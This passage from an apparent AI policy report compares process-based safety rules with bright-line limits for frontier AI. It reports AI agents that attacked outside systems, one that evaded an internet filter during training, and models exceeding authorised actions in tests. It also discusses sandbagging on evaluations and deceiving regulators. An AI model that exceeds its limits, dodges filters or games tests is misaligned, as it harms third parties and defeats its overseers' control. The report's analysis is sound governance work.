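Developers may also respond more to duties that outsiders can check. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties for not reporting affected chemical releases only when regulators could easily monitor the chemical. If AI developers behave similarly, a law might affect whether they publish a test result more than how hard they look for a dangerous capability.

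The studies provide much less evidence about catastrophes. A factory can estimate its releases each year and see whether its plan is working, and health officials can trace an outbreak to a particular juice. Catastrophic AI harm is too rare to give developers or regulators that kind of feedback. Cutting toxic releases by 11 to 15 percent is also worthwhile, but a rule that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion would leave at least 85 percent of it.

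Bennear's method will also be hard to repeat for frontier AI. She had thousands of plants, some subject to planning laws and some not. Only a handful of companies fall under California's heavier duties, and any of them that also operate in New York and Illinois will soon have to follow those states' laws too. Smaller developers are exempt from the heavier duties, but they would make a poor comparison group because they differ in resources and often in the models they build. Several of the large companies had also published safety frameworks before any law required them, so an evaluator would face the same difficulty as with the multinational drilling company.

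Researchers could still measure conduct. For example, they could count how many large developers used outside evaluators before and after California's law took effect, or track how long each tested a model before release. For common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, they could also measure whether the harms became less frequent. If a planning rule failed to reduce even those harms, it would be harder to believe that the same kind of rule was preventing catastrophes.

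## Paper compliance and gaming when firms write their own rules

Planning laws reduced pollution on average, but many companies' plans may have changed nothing. The National Academies observed that US pipeline regulators find flexible rules hard to justify because people worry that operators "might respond in perfunctory or uneven ways". Enforcing such rules also requires some trust in operators' ability and willingness to comply.

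### Four ways to comply without becoming safer

Suppose an AI developer promises in its framework to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It could keep this promise without making anyone safer, in at least four ways:

- It produces documents that change nothing. Staff run the tests after managers have fixed the launch date, and nobody who could delay the launch reads the results.
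- It draws the scope to leave out the worst hazard. Staff test the model as a chatbot, although customers will be able to connect it to software for designing proteins.
- It sets or moves a threshold so that it never binds. The developer promises to act only when a model outperforms the best virologists, and raises the threshold if a model gets close.
- It uses reviewers who depend on it. An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and so has a reason not to be too critical of this one.

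An inspector can often detect paper compliance in the strict sense by asking staff what they did differently because of the assessment. A narrow scope or a high threshold is harder to challenge, because staff may be following the firm's framework exactly.

All of this can happen without bad faith, because people who believe a system is safe may see little point in assessing it carefully.

### The Nimrod safety case

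On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which British military regulations had required since 2002. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official investigation and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

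BAE Systems, a defence company, did the first two phases of the safety case. It was assessing hazards from its own earlier designs, because its predecessors had installed the duct and the refuelling equipment. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire hazard was in both groups. BAE still gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", which resolved it on paper but did not make the aircraft any safer.

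QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser, and it approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Its customer was the project team responsible for the safety case, which may have made it less inclined to object. However, Haddon-Cave described its approach as lax and did not say that anyone had pressured it.

He traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But fuel had leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and a duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in 2004.

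Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described the result as "paper safety". Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed, so it could hardly have changed how they worked. He also found that safety cases for older military aircraft generally described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored the effects of age. Their scope therefore excluded a serious hazard, probably out of habit more than calculation.

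Auditors didn't correct these problems because they tended to check how people had produced a safety case, not whether it was right. A former rail inspector had told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could have the same weakness.

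Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", and he concluded that a careful one would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them, with the crews' help, instead of leaving them to industry. That advice is difficult to apply to frontier AI because the developer usually both builds and runs the model, so nobody outside the company has the knowledge that the Nimrod's crews had.

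### Setting out to prove that something is safe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case itself is at fault. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always make a case that a system is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence for it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of such an argument.

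METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily this could happen with AI. A developer that wanted to show the model was safe could cite only the lowest of METR's three estimates without saying anything false. Someone looking for ways the model might be dangerous would probably start with the highest.

Leveson's alternative is to start with what a system must never do and look for ways it could happen. She reports that when analysts applied her method to a new US missile defence system, they found so many ways it could launch a missile by mistake that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is her account of her own method, so it deserves some caution. Her method is also a process that a law could require, so her criticism applies to only one kind of process-based rule.

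Leveson overstates some of the evidence. In her slides, she says the Nimrod investigation mainly blamed the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave mostly blamed the organisations that wrote and checked the Nimrod safety case badly. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to regulate British offshore drilling, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it.

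Wilkinson accepted her point about confirmation bias. His remedy was a regulator that challenges each safety case rigorously, and he thought Britain and Australia had invested more in such regulators than the United States had. He also cited a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found that some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before they had to write a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also consider confirmation bias a credible concern, though they reject some other objections to safety cases, including the claim that companies only ever write them at the end of development.

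Leveson and her critics agree that someone has to try to prove the company wrong, and an AI regulator could hire people to do this.

### One safety system in many mines

Even when a company's leaders want a safety system to work, the people below them may not use it. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied two Australian mining companies. They visited 13 mines and interviewed 151 managers and workers there, and 12 people at the companies' head offices.

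Gunningham and Sinclair studied a company they call Minerals Inc, whose head office was committed to safety and had gone well beyond the legal requirements. They ranked five of its mines using five years of injury and audit data, and found that the worst performed twice as badly as the best. The written standards couldn't explain this difference, because every mine had to meet the same standards and undergo the same audits.

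The three worst mines all had severe distrust between workers and managers, unlike the two best. Some distrustful workers didn't report incidents because they feared punishment, or ignored procedures that they thought existed mainly to protect managers. Underground supervisors had been promoted from the crews and felt torn between the company and their friends. They often avoided the safety system or treated it as a formality. Some middle managers let overdue safety tasks pile up.

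The other company, which they call Coal Company, had left safety largely to each mine. It introduced company-wide standards partly because new government rules emphasised safety management systems. At one of its mines, workers had to complete a written safety analysis at the start of every shift and before each new job. Many said managers gave them no time to do this and got angry if they took it. An inspector who found a stack of completed cards would have learned very little about whether anyone had considered the hazards.

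Evidence from two companies can't show how common this is, and poor safety may cause distrust as well as result from it. But if workers at distrustful mines reported fewer of their injuries, the real safety gap may be larger than the recorded one. Gunningham and Sinclair claim only that a lack of trust may severely and "sometimes fatally" compromise such systems. They acknowledge that Australian mining became much safer as companies adopted these systems, and that Minerals Inc's overall record improved too.

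Most of their data concern injuries, but mistrust may also matter for disasters. Gunningham and Sinclair report in *A Cluster of Mistrust* that investigators of a collapse at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting beforehand.

The head office at Minerals Inc had more power over its mines than a regulator has over a company, but still couldn't make the system work at all of them. AI developers have fewer sites and no history of bitter strikes, but a researcher who finds a dangerous capability a week before a launch may also fear being blamed for the delay. A regulator who spoke only to executives could receive an honest description of a system that the engineers don't use.

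### Companies game outcome tests too

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States, and it paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

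The government set the emissions limit as a fixed number, so outcome-based rules don't prevent cheating. Carmakers can even game a test legally, for example by preparing the test car to use less fuel. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new European cars in 2015 used about 40 percent more fuel on the road than in the official test, up from about 9 percent in 2001.

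Developers can also comply fully with a prescriptive rule and achieve little. Coglianese and Crum point out that a ban on using race as a variable in AI models may not stop discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes.

A regulator choosing between types of rule therefore needs to know whether firms can game them, how easily outsiders could detect the gaming, and whether it would be illegal. To game the emissions limit, Volkswagen had to break the law and hide the violation. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen then blamed technical problems for more than a year, but it could not argue that the limit meant something else. An AI developer with a lax safety framework does not need to hide it, and there may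 be no breach to discover.

A fixed limit on an AI model's capabilities may be harder to check than a limit on exhaust gases. A developer could train a model to do badly on the official test, or avoid looking for the prompts that bring out its best performance. The model might also recognise the test without being designed to. Researchers could measure Volkswagen's emissions on the road, but they can't safely give a model to real terrorists to see whether it helps them.

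### Developers revise and interpret their own frameworks

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would lead the field and the world could become less safe.

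This argument may be right, in which case keeping the old promise would have been a mistake in the circumstances where it mattered most. Anthropic also changed its policy openly instead of breaking it in secret, and the new version requires risk reports from which outsiders may learn more. But a company can drop a limit it set for itself once it no longer thinks the limit is worth keeping, and here a commitment to stop was replaced mostly by commitments to plan and explain.

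A developer can also weaken a commitment by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's new law, because it had not applied certain safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. According to a Fortune report that month, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had complied with the law.

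OpenAI, which had written the ambiguous wording, kept the model on the market. The Midas Project couldn't ask a court to decide which reading was correct, because only California's attorney general can sue over such a breach. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but it isn't clear that they would treat a safety framework the same way.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a more powerful, unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers was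 to get the full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

This threshold was evidently low enough to matter. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI did restrict both its own work and its customers' access. However, OpenAI also decided which safeguards were adequate, and the rating led to a restricted release rather than none.

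The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The results show how much depends on the filters, but the tests did not measure how well the filters work. The institute reported the results on September 28, more than three weeks after the release began.

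### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers have also paused work they wanted to do. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

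In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

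News agencies gave different causes for the September pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in training had evaded an internet filter on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company both sets the test and decides whether it has been met.

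Outsiders could verify only part of what happened in each case:

| Event in 2026 | What outsiders could check | What they mostly had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The old and new policies | Whether a model was close to triggering the old promise |
| The Midas Project disputes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex | The framework's wording and OpenAI's explanation | OpenAI's internal tests of how long the model could work alone |
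| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" | How the public version responds to cyber requests; the UK institute's results | The tests behind the rating; how OpenAI controls full access |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | The companies' announcements | How much work stopped, and what changed before it resumed |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether OpenAI releases the model | The test results, and whether it had other reasons |

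The pauses and the shelved release are strong evidence that developers' safety processes are not only for show. A company that wanted only paperwork would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule. If the reports are accurate, an internal test changed an expensive decision, which is what a process-based rule is meant to do.

But in these cases the danger also threatened the companies. Agents that break into other organisations' computers can lead to lawsuits and government investigations, and few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's interests were therefore unusually close to the public's. They might be further apart for a model that follows instructions perfectly and knows a great deal about viruses, because such a model could please millions of customers and still contribute to a catastrophe if one of them misused it.

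## Why the same conditions can favour bright-line limits

Critics of process-based rules think that governments should set some limits themselves, at least where a developer has little commercial reason to hold back a dangerous model. They start from the same facts as the rules' defenders:

1. If the hazards are poorly understood, the developer may be wrong about them too.
2. If catastrophes are rare, a developer with a bad process may see no sign of it until it is too late.
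3. If most of the expertise sits in the firms, a regulator can't reliably tell a good process from a good document.
4. Outsiders can check a bright-line limit without trusting the developer's reasoning.

Therefore, governments should set some bright-line limits on frontier AI.

BP's hazard analyses and the Nimrod's safety case support the first three premises. But those premises show only that process-based rules are weak, and a badly placed limit could be worse. Premise 4 is true by definition, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can write such a limit for the dangers that matter. Economists have studied when a fixed limit does better than a more flexible rule, but none of the classic results concerns AI, and each depends on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

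### When falling slightly short is disastrous

Suppose a government wants a factory to cut its emissions but doesn't know how much the cuts will cost. It can order a fixed cut, or it can pay the factory for each unit cut and let the factory decide how much to do. The order achieves the right cut but may cost too much. If the government pays per unit, the factory can adjust to its actual costs, but the government won't know in advance how much emissions will fall.

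Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which mistake is worse. Let c be how fast each extra unit of safety becomes more expensive, b how fast it becomes less valuable, and σ the typical size of the government's error about the cost of an extra unit. The advantage of the fixed amount over the price is then approximately

σ²(b − c) / 2c²

The fixed amount does better whenever b is larger than c. If σ is 10, c is 2 and b is 8, it does better by 75. If b is 1 instead, it does worse by 12.5. A large b means that falling slightly short does great damage. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be reckless to offer a price per flight and hope that enough pilots accept.

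He compared limits with prices, not with process-based rules, but his model has an implication for those too. A process-based rule that leaves the level of safety to the developer, and charges nothing for danger, resembles a price of zero. The best price is at least as good as a price of zero, so a limit that beats the best price also beats such a rule. Defenders of process-based rules can reply that a required process may uncover cheap precautions or new facts about the harm, a possibility the model leaves out.

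Two of Weitzman's other findings favour limits over prices for frontier AI. Prices work better when there are many independent producers, because those with low costs then produce more, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers using similar technology. Prices work worse when safety is most expensive just when it is most valuable. The models that would earn the most from a wide release may well be the most dangerous, so a developer weighing its own costs would restrict those models the least.

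The condition about steep damage is harder to meet. Suppose a catastrophe costing 100 becomes possible once a model's capability passes some point on a scale from 0 to 10. If everyone knew the point was 6, a limit just below 6 would be an obvious choice. If the point were equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the expected damage would rise by 10 with each unit of capability. Because this rise is a straight line, b is zero, and by Weitzman's formula a charge of 10 per unit would do better than any limit.

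So the ignorance in premise 1 undermines one of the best theoretical reasons for a limit. Weitzman found that uncertainty about the benefits of safety doesn't affect the comparison, but he assumed the regulator knew how steep the curve was. His result supports limits when people know roughly where the danger begins.

### Limits that are cheap to check

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, focus on the cost of catching people who break the rules, which Weitzman set aside. They consider a government that wants less liquor sold on Sundays. A special tax on Sunday sales would let the keenest customers go on buying, but shops could record those sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to check the books. If Sunday sales are illegal, an inspector can drive past to see whether a shop is open, and any neighbour can report one that is.

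In their model, an inspector gains something from proving a violation, say 10. Proving it in court costs 4. Finding an unpaid tax costs another 8, while finding a breach of the ban costs nothing. The inspector will enforce the ban, at a cost of 4, and ignore the tax, which would cost 12. The ban stops some sales that do more good than harm, so an enforceable tax would be better. The ban beats an unenforceable tax only if the unrestricted activity does more harm than good overall.

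For frontier AI, a careless safety process is the counterpart of the unpaid tax. Detecting one can be very expensive, as premise 3 implies, but many possible limits on AI would also be expensive to check. A neighbour can't see what a company is training in its data centre, and a good test for a dangerous capability may cost far more than reading a safety framework.

Compliance is easiest to check when somebody outside the company is bound to notice a violation. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. If a law simply forbade developers to let their agents break into other people's computers, the victims would do much of the checking. But if a model quietly helped someone design a virus, no outsider would notice.

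The other condition, that the activity does more harm than good when unrestricted, also limits which bans the argument supports. The condition plausibly holds for the open release of a model that could guide amateurs through making a pandemic pathogen. It is much less plausible for frontier models as a whole, which people mostly use for harmless work. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument therefore favours a few narrow bans over a broad one.

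### Deciding before or after the fact

Drivers can know what a speed limit requires before they set off, but if the law requires only a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, called the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard, and separated this difference in timing from how complex a law is.

A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Suppose that working out a sound limit for AI models costs $10 million and checking each model against it costs $100,000, while judging each model on its merits without a limit costs $1 million. The limit is cheaper overall once there are at least twelve models to assess. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours standards for conduct that is infrequent and varied, because lawmakers writing rules for it would pay to settle many situations that may never come up.

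What matters here is how often the regulated conduct occurs, and developers release models far more often than models cause disasters. The rarity of catastrophes therefore counts less against bright-line limits than it might seem to. If five to eight companies each released three models a year, a regulator would face 15 to 24 decisions annually. On these invented costs, the limit would recoup its cost within a year, but usually not if lawmakers had to rework it every six months to keep up with the technology.

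Variety is the more serious problem for the counterargument. Kaplow's reasoning supports Coglianese and Crum's preference for flexible duties on general-purpose models, but it is a weaker objection to limits on the few routes to catastrophe that current laws name.

A standard that a court applies after harm occurs works reasonably well when the court can order whoever caused the harm to repair it, which it can't do after a catastrophe. A regulator could avoid this problem by judging each model before release, as Schuett and colleagues propose, but judging every model takes more work than checking it against a fixed limit, and the regulator would need the expertise to judge well.

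Large firms can also manipulate a standard. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), a regulator learns something about firms' costs by watching what they do before deciding what to require. But a single large bank may deliberately hold too little capital, expecting that the regulator won't insist on an expensive correction.

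An AI developer could do the same. Suppose a safeguard is worth 10 to the public and costs 6 to build in from the start, or 12 to add once customers depend on the model. A developer that leaves it out can expect a reasonable regulator not to require it later, because adding it would then cost more than it is worth. If the regulator had announced a rule in advance, the developer would have built in the safeguard for 6. But if building it in from the start cost 15, the same rule would waste 5. On these figures, the regulator should announce the rule only if it thinks there is at least a 56 percent chance that the initial cost is 6 rather than 15.

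Kotowski and colleagues find that standards look better the less the regulator knows about firms' costs. Frontier AI has a few powerful firms, which favours rules, but also great uncertainty, which favours standards. The model also assumes that the regulator knows what the safeguard is worth and can enforce its rule perfectly. An AI regulator could not be very confident of either.

### Harm that nobody can undo

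Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar decision, whether to develop a piece of wilderness. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such an activity to some extent.

The same conditions can favour bright-line limits because waiting preserves a choice. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 this year. There is a 90 percent chance that the model is safe and brings another 50 later, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and causes 300 in harm later. Publishing now is worth 10 + 45 − 30, or 25 on average. But if researchers can find out within a year whether the model is dangerous, society can wait and publish only if it is safe. Waiting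 is then worth 90 percent of 50, or 45 on average.

If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth only 15 and publishing at once would be better. The difference of 30 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument holds only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and waiting brings new information.

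So far the example gives no reason for an outsider to set the limit, since a developer that cared about all these effects would choose to wait. But suppose the developer receives all the benefits and can lose at most 20 if things go wrong. Publishing now is then worth 53 to it on average, and waiting is worth only 45, so it publishes. A temporary ban would correct this by making it wait.

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition about learning. Researchers can learn much by studying a model in the laboratory, but some facts emerge only when many people use it. A developer can offer access through its own servers and later switch the model off, which allows some learning without giving up control. But it can't take back dangerous instructions that a user has already obtained. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value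 need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing, and developers often have such choices.

Restrictions can also do irreversible harm. If a ban delays a medical discovery by a year, lifting the ban won't bring back the patients who died in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports pausing before irreversible steps for as long as somebody is using the pause to learn, but it doesn't support a permanent limit on capabilities. Irreversibility also seems to make little difference to Weitzman's comparison of taxes and quotas. Baldursson (2004) included it and reached much the same conclusions as a simpler model that ignored it.

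### Too ignorant to place a limit?

Coglianese and Crum object that fixed limits require a regulator to know "exactly the appropriate actions and outcomes" to write into law. A regulator that can't say what makes a model safe probably can't say where the danger begins either. Weitzman would have had some sympathy with this objection, since he thought naming the right quantity generally takes as much information as naming the right price.

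Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers were split on red lines for AI that automates AI research, but almost all favoured transparency. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it follows the abstract risk that people fear. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The sample was small and not random (182 people were invited), so the study is more useful for the researchers' arguments than for estimating how common each view is.

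Supporters of limits reply that it takes less knowledge to prohibit a clear danger than to certify safety. They are logically right, because a regulator certifying a model must consider every serious way it could cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of, but needs to find only one to prohibit it. For example, if novices in a supervised trial, working with a harmless virus, can use the model to carry out the hardest steps in making a dangerous one, the regulator doesn't need to know what else the model might do. Toxicologists can likewise know that a dose would kill almost anyone without knowing the largest safe dose.

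But this knowledge determines only where the regulator can put the limit with confidence. For example, experts might agree that models below 20 on some scale are safe and that models above 60 are intolerable, but disagree about everything in between. The regulator would need little knowledge to set the limit at either 60 or 20, but a limit at 60 would leave the whole disputed range to the developers, and a limit at 20 would forbid all of it. To defend a limit at 40, the regulator would need to know more about the risks within the disputed range than it does.

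The reply therefore justifies an outer limit with some other kind of control below it, but not relying on limits alone. This combination resembles the capped discretion that did best in the worked example on delegation.

Bright-line limits also fail for some dangers. A model that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them, so even a very high score doesn't show that the model does more harm than good. A limit also needs a reliable measurement, which METR couldn't get for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can write a limit for a hazard that nobody has imagined, but a developer with a good process might look for one.

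Ignorance is a problem for process-based rules as well, because a regulator that doesn't know where to set a limit will struggle to judge whether a developer's own threshold is sensible. Even when the regulator can't tell, a process-based rule lets the developer use whatever it knows, while a limit leaves the public with the regulator's guess. This puts the limit at a disadvantage only to the extent that the developer knows better and wants to act on it.

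### The price of a misplaced limit

A limit that is too strict deprives the public of the benefits of the models it forbids. Coglianese and Crum mention AI tools that find tumours which well-trained radiologists miss. A ban defined by general capability could block useful tools along with dangerous ones. Italy's data protection regulators at first prohibited ChatGPT altogether, which stopped harmless uses too.

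Such losses may still be worth accepting. Suppose a limit blocks a model that would bring $5 billion of benefits if it were safe, but might instead cause $1 trillion of harm. Blocking it is the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.5 percent, so the limit could be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be worthwhile. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would do more harm than good. The regulator can't learn from experience which figure is closer to the truth, so it has to rely on disputed estimates.

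The calculation also assumes that blocking the model prevents the catastrophe. If there is a 50 percent chance that a developer in another country would release something equally dangerous anyway, the break-even point doubles to about 1 percent. Developers can also move work out of public view without leaving the country. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. A limit on public release would not cover those models, and might give companies another reason to keep them private.

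Companies also adapt to the exact wording of a limit. Glaeser and Shleifer recount that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts instead. An AI developer facing a cap on training compute could train just below it and get more from each operation, or improve the model after training. The reason to cap compute is that it roughly indicates what a model can do, and these adaptations would make it a worse indicator every year the cap stayed in force.

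Customers and officials may also mistake compliance for safety. On the imaginary scale, a model at 59 would be legal under a limit of 60. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed the government's test, even though some experts would consider it far too dangerous to release.

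## Whether catastrophic AI outcomes can be written as enforceable red lines

A legislature could forbid any AI model from contributing to the deaths of more than 50 people, but nobody could enforce this limit until after those deaths had occurred. A useful red line has to apply to something that happens earlier, and somebody has to notice a breach in time to act.

### Five things a law can forbid

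| What the law forbids | Example | When a breach becomes visible | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | A model contributes to 50 deaths | After the harm | The public, although the model's part may be hard to prove |
| **Capability** | A model can guide novices through making a virus | After training, if someone runs a good enough test | Usually the developer; outside testers if they have access |
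| **Behaviour** | A model breaks into a computer system | When the model acts, or later | The victim, or a developer that reads its logs |
| **Activity** | A company publishes a dangerous model's weights, or lets AI run its research unsupervised | At once for publication; perhaps never for internal research | Everyone for publication; only staff for internal research |
| **Input** | A company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Before or during training | The company, its data centre and perhaps its chip supplier |

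An input limit gives the most warning, because a company decides how much computing power to use before it trains the model. But it is the least closely related to the harm, since a model trained with 10^26 operations may be harmless.

A model can have a dangerous capability before anyone knows about it, so a developer could cross a capability line by accident when it finishes a training run. Legislators can avoid punishing such accidents by combining a limit on capabilities with a limit on activities. For example, they could forbid companies to release any model that fails a stated test for dangerous capabilities.

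### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, produced an influential early list. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a person expressly agrees and helps;
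- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

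Somebody still has to decide what counts as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious", so these are not yet bright-line limits. The scientists knew this and called for methods of testing the lines to be developed before models came close to crossing them. Judging by OpenAI's "Critical" rating, GPT-6 Astra may already be over the cyberattack line when its filters are off, but there is still no agreed test for that line.

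The red line on deception is also hard to enforce, because a model crosses it by making regulators believe something false. The better a model was at deceiving them, the more likely it would be to pass the test.

IDAIS would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, for example through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that developers should demonstrate this to their national authorities. But developers can't yet give quantified assurances of this kind, as Bengio and colleagues found, so a strict reading of the requirement would ban most frontier models today. Under a lenient reading, developers would submit another safety document for regulators to judge.

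### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The campaign leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats and does not endorse any specific red line.

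Some proposed red lines restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions. Others concern the systems themselves, such as a ban on systems that people can't shut down immediately after losing control of them. One proposed line would cover AI that finds and exploits security flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A developer couldn't test for this by examining its model alone, because the result also depends on how fast everyone else installs repairs.

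The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months and report that the same six areas came up independently each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Participants probably knew the usual candidates already, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Agreeing on an area is also much easier than agreeing on a limit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from one of these meetings, lists seven areas but cautions that participants did not fully agree on the specific lines.

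The campaign cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. That treaty's inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Jackson and colleagues point out that such treaties treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. But inspectors can't find and weigh an AI capability as they can a stockpile of nerve agent, because the capability exists in the same file as the model's harmless abilities.

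By late November 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines of the kind the campaign wanted. On November 9, political leaders and AI companies signed the Paris Call, in which developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and create ways to interrupt their models (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). The French announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, 2026). Later that month, the UN Secretary-General was still asking countries to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

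Years of talks on autonomous weapons produced only a plan to work towards an accord by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). So far, governments have found it easier to agree on tests and reports than on prohibitions.

### Banning superintelligence

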